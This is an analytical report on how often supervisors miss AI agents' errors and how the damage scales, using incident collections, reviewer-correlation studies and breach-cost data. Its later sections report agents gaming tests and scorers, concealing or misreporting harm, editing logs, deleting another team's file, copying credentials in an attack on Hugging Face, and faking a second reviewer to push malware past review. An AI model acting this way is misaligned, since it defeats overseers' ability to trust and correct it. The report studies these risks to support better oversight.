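Of the four studies, only Yan's systematically records when people noticed a problem. They noticed during the action in 9 episodes, after it but before further effects in 5, and only after damage in 16. Nobody noticed before the action began, but this is weak evidence that people rarely catch problems that early, because Yan looked for cases with real consequences, which would exclude most cases where a user spotted the danger and refused. The other figures are not general rates, because Yan deliberately chose well-documented cases.

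GitHub issues are self-reported, so the person who found the error was typically the one using the agent. Several users learned of the error from a side effect. One agent put an invisible faulty character into a text file, and the user found out days later when another program stopped treating the file as text. By then the backups contained the same fault, so restoring one brought it back. In another case, a "demo mode" switched off a user's safety rules for three days while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem.

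The longest delay in discovering an error in these accounts is six months. A developer had asked Claude Code to set up a small database, and the agent chose one that cost $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data. According to Al Hasan and Biswas, the developer found out from a bill for $2,400, when the work should have cost about $30. An error that breaks nothing and costs nothing, such as an extra copy of customers' bank details, might never be noticed. Supervisors can't rely on the agent's own account to reveal such errors, since in ROGUE-AI's simulations one Google model's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

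Noticing an error did not always end the exposure. People fully contained the problem in 6 of Yan's 30 episodes, partly contained it in 8, and tried but failed in 8. In the rest, the user did not try or the outcome is unknown. One user typed "STOP" while the agent was making unwanted edits. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work.

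### Why harmless errors leave no record

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) includes a field account that shows how little a company may record when nothing is lost. Three developers on one team had switched off approval requests to work faster, and their agents could reach production databases. During debugging, two of the agents issued commands to delete whole tables from live systems. The tables were temporary; the developers had created them shortly before and planned to rebuild them. Reviewers found the deletions authorised and harmless, so the organisation did not treat them as security incidents.

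The agents deleted the right tables, so these were not strictly near misses. But the controls could not distinguish a temporary table from an important one. If an agent had deleted the wrong table and that table also happened to be disposable, the database log would have contained the same kind of entry, and nobody would have had a reason to report the error. Salomon and colleagues, who work for a security company, describe a single confidential case and do not claim to know how common such events are.

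The registry's figures suggest that this gap is large. Of its 92 records of failures without an attacker, 87 involved actual harm and 5 did not. Agents' harmful errors are unlikely to outnumber their harmless ones by 17 to 1, so people probably rarely write up errors that do no damage.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started from logs instead of complaints. It analysed 20,574 coding sessions that developers had made public, and used an AI model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent. In 90.5% of these episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. About 8.5% damaged code or systems, and 11 episodes (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse. By contrast, Al Hasan and Biswas rated 60% of their confirmed failures as high or critical. The two studies used different severity scales, but selective reporting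 probably explains much of such a large gap.

Tang and colleagues counted an episode in the logs only if the developer objected, so their data also omit errors that the developer never noticed. In the episodes where the log showed a fix, the agent made it after an objection in 91% of cases and unprompted in 3%. Many of these errors would probably have remained if the developer had said nothing.

Trends are hard to interpret for similar reasons. ROGUE-AI's catalogue contains 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more error-prone, but people may also have used them more or written about them more. To calculate a rate, researchers would need the total number of actions agents took, and none of the collections includes that figure.

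### Estimating the errors nobody found

A company can examine its own systems more thoroughly than anyone can from a public collection of incidents. It has at least three ways to estimate how many errors its supervisors missed.

One way to estimate how many genuine errors reviewers miss is to plant errors, as Anthropic did, and measure how many of those they miss. Suppose a company hides 20 faulty changes among ordinary pull requests and reviewers catch 12, a miss rate of 40%. If they catch 30 genuine errors in the same period, those are probably about 60% of the total, which means there were about 50 and reviewers missed about 20. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are more obvious, the company will underestimate how many genuine errors it missed.

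The company should also count how often reviewers reject sound work. ROGUE-AI used AI reviewers to check its simulations. In a test on 26 simulations, the reviewers and automatic checks rejected all 8 that had known faults, but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. A test on only the faulty simulations would have missed those wrongful rejections.

Re-auditing old logs avoids having to invent realistic errors. A specialist could take a random sample of 500 agent sessions that supervisors had already approved and study each one without time pressure. Finding errors in 5 of them would suggest a rate of 1%, or about 200 faulty sessions in an archive of 20,000. With so few errors in the sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 90 to 460. The sample must be random because choosing sessions that look suspicious would inflate the estimate.

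The specialist also has to judge each action against the agent's instructions instead of looking for complaints, and can find only what the logs contain. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) ran tests of about two minutes and repeatedly stopped the log-collection software for 15 to 45 seconds. On average, 6.8% of the agents' actions then appeared in no log.

A company can also commission two independent audits of the same work and see how much their findings overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose audit A finds 40 errors, audit B finds 30, and 20 errors appear in both. B found 20 of A's 40 errors, or half. If B finds half of all errors, its 30 must be half of the total:

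total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

Together the audits found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20), so an estimated 10 went undetected. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere between about 50 and 70.

The calculation assumes that the audits are independent, so B is as likely to find an error that A missed as one that A found. If both audits tend to miss the same kinds of errors, this assumption fails and the estimate is too low. Suppose the agent made another 40 errors by running commands inside a database, where neither audit looked. The audits would still find 40 and 30 errors, with 20 in common, and the estimate would still be 60. But the true total would be 100, leaving 50 errors undiscovered instead of ten. A milder version of the problem occurs when some errors are easier to find than others. Both audits then find the same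 easy ones, and the large overlap makes the search look nearly complete.

The estimate can also be too high. If the auditors divide the systems between them, they will have few findings in common, and an overlap of 10 instead of 20 would double the estimated total to 120. The estimate also rises if they describe the same error so differently that nobody recognises the match.

Theodoro's experiment shows how badly shared blind spots can distort an estimate, although it counted missing log entries, not errors. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions. When Theodoro compared the logs with a record of the system's final state, the estimated range included the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. With two logs that had lost entries during the same interruptions, the range included the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimates were 54 actions too low on average. These estimates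 also looked more precise, with a typical range about 4 actions wide instead of 32.

Software engineers have long used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces this use to Eick and colleagues, who applied it to 13 review sessions without knowing the true number of defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates, so a total based on two audits is only a rough guide.

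Comparing two public collections in this way would not reveal how many errors went undetected. Kumar and colleagues warn that duplicate reports cannot show how many events went undisclosed or undiscovered, because their sources overlap and are not a random sample. An error that nobody noticed cannot appear in either collection.

Within a company, the two audits should use different evidence. One team could read the agent's logs while another inspects the live system for people with access they shouldn't have, or for copies of data that nobody asked for. The second team could then find an error that has no log entry, which two teams reading the same log would miss.

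## How the damage depends on the setting and on the review

The number of errors that supervisors miss isn't enough to predict the harm, because one error in a live database can close a business, while twenty on a test system may waste only an afternoon. A simple formula helps separate the causes of the damage, although several of the cases don't fit it.

### A formula for expected damage

Expected damage is the average loss a company would suffer if it could repeat the same work many times:

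expected damage = actions × error rate × miss rate × loss per missed error

Some harm happens at once and some builds up until somebody stops it, so the loss has two parts:

loss per missed error = immediate loss + (loss per hour × hours in the exposure window)

An agent that deletes the only copy of a file causes nearly all the loss immediately. If an agent gives the wrong people access to customer records, the harm may be small in the first minute and grow with every hour the access lasts.

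The miss rate in this formula must include errors that nobody reviewed, so it can be much higher than the share of errors that reviewers miss in the work they check.

In an invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong, making 50 errors. Human reviewers miss 5 of these errors if they catch 90%, and 20 if they catch 60%.

Now suppose only the setting changes. On a test copy with backups, a missed error immediately costs $50 in staff time, plus $5 for every hour it disrupts other tests. On a production system without backups, the same error immediately costs $20,000 in lost data, plus $1,000 an hour in lost sales. If people take ten hours to stop it in either setting, the error costs a total of $100 on the test copy and $30,000 in production.

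| Setting | Review catches 90% | Review catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy with backups | $500 | $2,000 |
| Production system without backups | $150,000 | $600,000 |

The better review cuts the damage to a quarter, but moving from the test copy to production multiplies it by 300, so the weaker review on the test copy is still far safer than the better review in production. The ratios depend on the numbers chosen, but a company worried about its reviewers should probably look first at what its agents can reach and whether it could restore the data.

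The setting also determines how much review is worth paying for. If the better review takes an extra 20 seconds per action, it adds about 56 hours of work a month, which costs $3,300 at $60 an hour. That is well worth paying in production, where the better review prevents $450,000 of damage, but not on the test copy, where it prevents $1,500.

Faster detection and better backups reduce different parts of the loss. In the production example, finding errors after one hour instead of ten would cut the total loss per error from $30,000 to $21,000. Backups that reduced the immediate loss from $20,000 to $2,000 would cut the total from $30,000 to $12,000. If an agent exposes private data, backups would not help, but faster detection might prevent most of the harm.

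The damage also depends on who controls the affected systems. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, or agents operate on the open internet with no central authority. A company in the first setting can stop its agents and repair the damage itself. On the open internet, it may have to ask a stranger to repair it, as AISI would have had to if the maintainer had released the malware from AISI's agent.

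### Why extra reviewers may add little

Adding reviewers lowers the miss rate only if they don't all miss the same errors. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss an error only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time, so on average fewer than one of the 50 errors in the invented example would pass. But if all three have the same blind spot, they miss the same 20%, and 10 errors pass.

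Real reviewers usually miss some of the same errors, but not all. Suppose 10% of errors are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because the relevant command never appears in the code under review, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the rest. One reviewer then misses 20% of all errors, two together miss 11.1%, and three miss 10.1%. The second reviewer nearly halves the misses, but the third barely helps, and adding more can't bring the rate below 10%.

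There is good evidence that AI reviewers' mistakes overlap this much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of the pairs. If their mistakes had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair on average, but they were all wrong on 51.

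Kohli converts such an overlap into a number of "effective votes", the number of independent reviewers who would provide as much information:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so their votes were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At the same correlation, adding more models could not raise this number above about 2.6.

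The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, so unanimous approval from AI reviewers is less reassuring than it looks.

Kohli tested whether the models may all have made mistakes on ambiguous sentence pairs by grouping the pairs according to how much the human annotators disagreed. This explained only about 7% to 14% of the shortfall, depending on how fine the groups were. A more serious limitation is that judging sentences differs from checking an agent's commands. Also, if a company lets any one reviewer block a change, the pairs that all nine models got wrong matter more than the majority vote.

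A larger panel did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models on the same kinds of task were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes by a similar measure. They could make panels of five or seven slightly more accurate and considerably more diverse by replacing one or two members. The swaps removed some of the most accurate models, which duplicated one another, and added less accurate models that made different mistakes. A company choosing a second AI reviewer might therefore do better with a weaker model that makes different mistakes than with one closely related to the first.

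Human reviewers can also miss the same errors, partly because they know that somebody else is checking. Psychologists call it social loafing when people make less effort in a team than alone. Cymek (2024) tested this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, using images that imitated mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched the images alone and 40 searched them in pairs, one partner after the other.

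Cymek found no sign of loafing when the second inspectors could not see what the first had marked. When they could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors. In both experiments, the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

Older studies that Cymek reviews were less encouraging. In a simulated chemical plant, people in pairs each checked the automation so much less than people working alone that a pair's combined checking did not differ significantly from one person's. In a study of document checking, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors if a highly reliable person had already read the document. Reviewers of pull requests can usually see earlier comments and approvals, which may make them check less carefully too. A team could hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has finished, although this may take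 more time and produce more false alarms.

Research on baggage and cancer screening finds that people who seldom encounter a target often overlook it when it appears. Airports try to counter this by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images. If the same happens to people who supervise agents, the miss rate in the formula rises as the error rate falls. Suppose a better agent makes 5 errors a month instead of 50, and its supervisors now miss 40% of them instead of 10%. The agent makes 90% fewer errors, but the number missed falls by only 60%, from five a month to two.

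### How an undetected error grows

The formula uses a constant loss per hour for convenience, but this is often wrong because an error can spread to other work or give somebody else the means to do much greater harm.

Other people and agents may build on an error that a reviewer misses. In the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents kept and reused the faulty information in 74. Evidence of the error was available before the failure in 68 runs, but agents acted on it in only 7. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to correct the problem in 35 runs. In 56 others, the error came from something like the plan or the instructions, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

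Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier test in a simulated software company. An agent needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. The account still had the false name when the run ended. In a real company, staff might then have sent Turner's confidential messages to the wrong account, and whoever corrected the name would also have had to trace those messages.

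An attacker may also find the error. If an agent leaves a database open to the internet, the company might lose nothing for weeks and then lose everything in an hour. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of finding the database each day. The chance that it has been found is 2% after one day, 25% after two weeks and over 97% after six months. Closing the database in the first week would prevent most of the expected harm, but by the seventh month it would probably be too late.

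Once one attacker has access, others may get it almost immediately. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median time between one criminal group's break-in and its handing the access to another group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. If a supervisor puts off a minor alert, the incident may become much more serious before they review it.

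Leaked passwords and access tokens can spread the damage to other organisations. Kutscher describes attackers who break into a software supplier, steal the keys stored there and use them to enter its customers' systems. An agent that copies such a key into a public file exposes every system that accepts the key. Deleting the file doesn't help if somebody has already copied the key, so the owner has to cancel it. At OpenAI, agents shared credentials on their message board, and any agent that read them could use them.

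Finally, a later step may make a repairable error permanent. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups, which block access to data and demand payment, now destroy backups. Companies also delete old backups routinely. If a company keeps copies for 30 days and discovers an agent's error 31 days after it began corrupting records, every remaining copy may contain the corruption. The company then can't recover records that it could have restored, with tedious work, a day earlier.

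Logs can expire before anyone discovers a problem. Kutscher notes that many organisations keep logs for 90 days, while one kind of malware has stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. By the time anyone finds it, the logs that would show how the attacker got in are gone. A company that discovers an agent's old access error might likewise be unable to tell whether anyone had exploited it.

### What late discovery costs

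The best figures on delay concern data breaches in general, and most of those involve attackers. No comparable survey covers errors by agents.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, based on 602 organisations that had suffered one. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the same research found that organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. Breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, and longer ones cost $5.65 million.

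Some of this $1.33 million gap would probably remain even if every company found its breaches sooner, because a large, well-hidden breach is likely to take longer to find and to cost more anyway. SecureWorld is therefore too confident in attributing the gap almost entirely to speed.

A large part of the cost nevertheless seems not to depend on delay. The overall average cost is about halfway between the averages for short and long breaches, so each group probably contains about half of the cases. If the short breaches lasted 120 days on average, the long ones must have averaged about 374 days to give the overall mean of 247. A straight line between the two groups then starts at a fixed cost of about $3.7 million, roughly three-quarters of the average total, and rises by about $5,200 a day. The 120 days is a guess, but guesses of 60 or 150 days also put well over half of the cost in the fixed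 part.

IBM instead puts the cost at $1,100 an hour, apparently by dividing the whole average cost of a breach by the 183 days it takes to identify one. Saving an hour would be worth that much only if a breach discovered immediately cost nothing. By the rough estimate above, saving an hour would be worth about $220.

Mandiant reports a median of 14 days before anyone detected an intrusion in 2025, which is much shorter than IBM's figures but doesn't contradict them. A few very long cases can greatly raise a mean but hardly affect a median, which is the middle value. If five companies detect intrusions after 5, 10, 14, 100 and 900 days, the median is 14 days but the mean is about 206. The two organisations also studied different breaches, and Mandiant's figure excludes the time taken to contain the intrusion.

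Mandiant found that spies and North Korean workers hired under false identities went undiscovered for a median of 122 days. These intruders try to stay unnoticed, while a ransomware group eventually reveals itself by demanding money. The time it takes to discover agents' errors probably varies just as much, depending on whether the errors break anything people use.

Organisations first detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's investigations and learned of it from outside in the rest. A company that supervises agents therefore also needs an easy way for outsiders to report problems, and someone with the authority to act on those reports.

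### When an average is the wrong guide

Expected damage is a sensible measure when a company can absorb each loss and correct the cause before losses accumulate. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), calls such a situation low-stakes. Any small number of decisions has little effect, so only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

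Christiano's more formal version sets a target for how far an AI system may fall short of one that always does what people want. Over N decisions, the total shortfall should grow no faster than this quantity:

ρ × k × √N

Here ρ is the most that one bad decision can cost, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can correct it. If ρ is $20 and k is 100, the limit on the total cost, ignoring a constant multiplier, is $2 million over a million decisions, or $2 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is $20 million, or 20 cents per decision. The total keeps rising, but the average cost of learning from mistakes shrinks towards zero. Mathematicians can prove such limits for simple learning problems, and Christiano argues informally that something similar should hold for neural networks.

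Multiplying ρ, the most damage one decision can do, by k, the most decisions the agent makes before somebody corrects it, gives a rough test of the stakes. An agent that can refund customers up to $20, and that somebody corrects after at most 500 decisions, can lose up to $10,000 before the correction. Most companies could absorb that loss. If an agent holds a token that can delete the only copy of a $5 million database, ρ is $5 million and one decision can cause the entire loss. This situation is high-stakes because a single missed error can be irreversible, and retraining the agent afterwards won't restore the database.

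A low average loss can make a high-stakes arrangement look safe. Suppose one in 100,000 of an agent's actions would destroy that database, and a review catches 90% of these. Over 10,000 actions, the chance of losing the database is about 1% and the expected damage is $50,000, a third of the $150,000 in the earlier production example. But the actual loss will be either nothing or $5 million, and a company with $2 million in the bank would not survive the larger loss. Over a million actions, the chance of losing the database rises to 63%.

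An insurer that covers a thousand such companies could reasonably use the average and expect about ten losses. But the average would mislead even the insurer if the companies all used the same model with the same flaw, because many of them could then lose their databases in the same week.

The overall miss rate can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose that 49 of an agent's 50 errors would each cost $100 and the other would cost $1 million. If a review has a 10% chance of missing each error, the expected loss is about $100,000. If it instead has a 50% chance of missing the $1 million error, the overall miss rate rises only to 10.8%, but the expected loss rises to about $500,000. A company therefore needs to know the miss rate for the most dangerous errors separately, and these are usually too rare to measure it without deliberately planting some.

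Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate in thousands of small steps that people don't understand. An agent might give one more employee access to a folder each time somebody complains, until the whole company can read the payroll. No single grant would matter much, but correction only works if somebody recognises the errors. If nobody does, k has no limit.

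People can sometimes turn a high-stakes action into a low-stakes one without improving the agent or the reviewer. Railway did this when it added a 48-hour delay before its API permanently deletes a volume. Setting spending limits or releasing a change to 1% of users first has a similar effect. This doesn't work for every action. For example, nobody can recall private data once a stranger has copied it.

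### The cases compared

The table summarises the seven main cases, of which those at OpenAI and AISI most clearly involved wrongdoing.

| Case | Point of review | Why it got through, or didn't | Exposure window | Who found it | Reach | Reversibility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | None before the agent posted | An employee followed the advice, apparently without a test | Almost two hours | Not public | Company and user data, open to other staff | Meta could close the access, but not undo any reading | Sev 1 incident, no known misuse |
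| US military | A closer look before the boarding | Officials found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo | Unknown | Military officials | Aircraft and a boarding party | None after a boarding | Officials cancelled the operation |
| Amazon's Kiro | No second approval | Nobody else had to agree | 13-hour outage | Not public | One reporting service in one region | Engineers could rebuild it | Outage, no reported data loss |
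| PocketOS | None confirmed | The host deleted the data without asking for confirmation | Nine seconds to delete, about three days to recover | PocketOS, within ten minutes | Production database and visible backups | Only through the host's separate backup | Full recovery after a weekend of disruption |
| Moonwell | AI tool, human reviewers, test and vote | No check compared the price with the market | Four minutes for new borrowing, about five days for the price | Monitoring systems | Loans involving cbETH | None, only compensation | $1.78 million of bad debt |
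| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A sighting in May, alerts in June and July | Staff misjudged how serious the activity was | Just over two days in Hugging Face, first signs over six weeks earlier | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 41 Hugging Face servers, other companies' accounts, OpenAI's secrets | Owners could replace credentials, but not recall data | Agents copied private code and data |
| AISI | Review of a pull request | A student ran the code and warned the maintainer | None for the refused code, three days before AISI noticed | A student and the maintainer | The project's developers and users | Difficult after installation | The maintainer refused the code |

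The public accounts of these cases never show the person who gave the AI its task catching the error before it took effect. This is partly a selection effect, as in the public collections of incidents. The accounts are also incomplete. Meta, for example, has not published the internal incident report that The Information used as a source for its original story, and that report may record who noticed the exposed data.

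Nobody has published the number of actions or the error rate behind any of the cases, so the formula could not have predicted the damage, but it can still help explain some of the differences. Amazon and PocketOS both lost something live to a deletion without a second check, but the immediate loss was far greater at PocketOS, as it was for the production system in the invented example. The incident at Meta lasted almost two hours but did less known harm than the nine-second one at PocketOS, so the length of an exposure window is a poor measure of severity by itself.

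The formula also fits Moonwell's reviews, as long as their miss rates aren't multiplied as if they were independent. But it badly mispredicts how Moonwell's losses grew. The bots soon ran out of vulnerable loans, whereas at the pace of the first four minutes they would have taken more than a million cbETH by February 18. A company that expected steady losses would have greatly overestimated the benefit of correcting the price on the second day.

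In the case of the Chinese ship, the loss could be a war, and nobody can reliably estimate how much harm a war would do or how likely it is. Multiplying two guesses would give a number that looks precise but has little basis, so a compulsory check of the sources makes more sense than a calculation.

The more basic assumption that errors happen separately does not hold in OpenAI's case. About 700 agents joined the attack after sharing messages, so one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did. Doubling the number of agents in such a system could more than double the damage, because each new agent can use the others' findings and add its own.

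The miss rate also varies when an agent works against its reviewers. AISI's agent tried three versions of its malware and invented a second reviewer to vouch for the code. A company that had measured its miss rate on accidental errors would have learned little about its chance of stopping that agent.

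## How severe undetected wrongdoing could become

Over many tasks, an agent's wrongdoing could do more harm than honest mistakes. A single act, such as deleting a database, does the same damage whether the agent made a mistake or defied an instruction. But an agent may repeat wrongdoing because it helps with the task, it may hide what it did, and many copies of the same AI model may behave the same way. The evidence for these factors is uneven, and some of them also apply to honest mistakes.

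### Cheating that helps with the task

Honest mistakes also recur, as the ROGUE-AI simulations showed. But rigging a failing test helps an agent finish its work, while a mistake such as deleting the wrong file rarely does. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and cannot complete 100 of them honestly. If it slips at random in 1% of tasks, it makes 10 errors. If it cheats whenever it is stuck, it cheats 100 times, all on the hardest tasks, which a supervisor is probably least able to check.

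Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Clear rules greatly reduced it in one study but did not stop it, which suggests that misunderstanding is not the only cause. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% with ordinary instructions and 8.5% with the strictest ones, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the strictest rules, and four models cheated more when told not to.

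Cheating rates also differ enormously between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

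| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small gaps near the top of the table mean little. Uncertainty of that size can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

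A low rate in one setting doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in July, all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. AISI counted as cheating any action that broke an explicit rule or went outside the exercise, and nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI's AI monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

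The rate of cheating does not measure its severity. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of 100,000 tasks does so 800 times, compared with 628 times for one that cheats in 62.8% of 1,000 tasks, and a single act could do more harm than all the others combined. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the harm could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect.

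So far, most reported misbehaviour has done little harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them as negligible and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Many of the reports describe overeager agents rather than deliberate cheating.

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays the argument that cheating on trivial tasks is a warning about important ones. Faisal cites some support for this from Anthropic research in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. But an agent that rigs a practice exercise won't necessarily falsify a bank's accounts, and no published test measures how well the first behavior predicts the second.

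### When an agent hides what it did

Agents sometimes conceal their wrongdoing. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched for real cases of scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people intended. It found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in more than 183,420 transcripts that users had posted on X. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. None of the incidents was catastrophic.

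The count of 698 overstates concealment because it includes "scheming-related" behaviour such as openly ignoring an instruction. The rise is also hard to interpret, because people may have used agents more or given them longer tasks, though more talk about scheming can't explain all of it. Like other public collections, this one lacks the best-hidden cases.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller collection, gives a better idea of how well agents hide what they do. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them the agent overstepped its task and deceived somebody, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if it had been in place. METR chose these cases partly because they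 were interesting, and it cannot rule out much worse ones that companies missed or did not report.

Constantin reports that most of the models AISI caught cheating would not admit it when asked. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly tried to fool an automated scorer rather than people. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents also edited some logs, though apparently not the ones used for the investigators' transcripts. This is encouraging only as long as agents cannot reach the logs that investigators rely on.

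Even clumsy concealment can delay discovery. Suppose a company audits its systems once a week, and each audit has a 50% chance of exposing a problem. Discovery then takes two audits on average (1 ÷ 0.5). If the agent disguises the problem and the chance falls to 5%, discovery takes an average of 20 audits. A problem that costs $10,000 a week would then cost about $200,000 instead of $20,000.

Concealment also makes past records less informative. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 agent runs and finds no wrongdoing. If the review would have caught every case, the company can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, because at any higher rate it would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. If the review catches only one hidden act in ten, the company can be equally confident only that the rate is below 3%. And if an agent misbehaves only where it expects no review, the company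 learns almost nothing about unreviewed runs from the 1,000 it checked.

Estimates of cheating can depend heavily on how runs are audited. Earlier audits of similar hacking exercises found cheating in 0.3% of logs in one case and 3.4% of successful runs in another. Kouremetis had every run audited individually and found that 37.1% of successes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. Better auditing may not explain the whole gap, because the newer models may have cheated more, but anyone relying on the earlier figures would have expected far less cheating.

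### Many copies of one model

Unrelated companies may run agents on the same AI model. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of doing something harmful in a given week. If the chances are independent, about 10 copies misbehave each week. If all the copies respond to the same trigger, nothing happens in most weeks, but about once every two years all 1,000 misbehave in the same week. The average is the same, but a company or government that could cope with 10 incidents at once might not cope with 1,000.

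Shared blind spots can produce the same pattern in honest mistakes, but wrongdoing may be unique in how it spreads when one agent sees that cheating worked for another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so they could pass it only by breaking a stated rule. The honest options were to fail that test or report it.

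When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could read what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Once that record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Copies of the same model therefore mostly acted alike after seeing the same thing. A company that tested such an agent only alone would badly underestimate the risk of it cheating in a team.

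Catching the first cheat did not reliably stop the spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats and the record marked nearly all of them as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats also cheated. A supervisor who finds a cheat may therefore also need to remove it from places where other agents will read it. Warnings from honest agents limited the spread. In networks of 256 agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents were silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

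On a second problem in those networks, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though its 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests shows that this result doesn't hold for every task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks involved the same kind of faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary teams of agents.

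The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that copies can not only imitate each other but also cooperate. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to provide information for the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Having many copies can also help supervisors, because a flaw found in one copy gives the developer a reason to check or stop all of them, but someone must first find the flaw.

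### Wrongdoing inside AI companies

AI companies use agents to write training code, build safety tests and analyse the results. Suppose an agent makes a safety test slightly too easy so that its own work will pass. The next model passes the test despite a serious flaw, and engineers use that model to help design tests for its successor. Someone who finds the faulty test a year later can fix it in an afternoon, but may have to retest or retrain every model that relied on it. An honest mistake could have the same effects, but wrongdoing is the greater concern if later agents keep making the same kind of change and conceal it.

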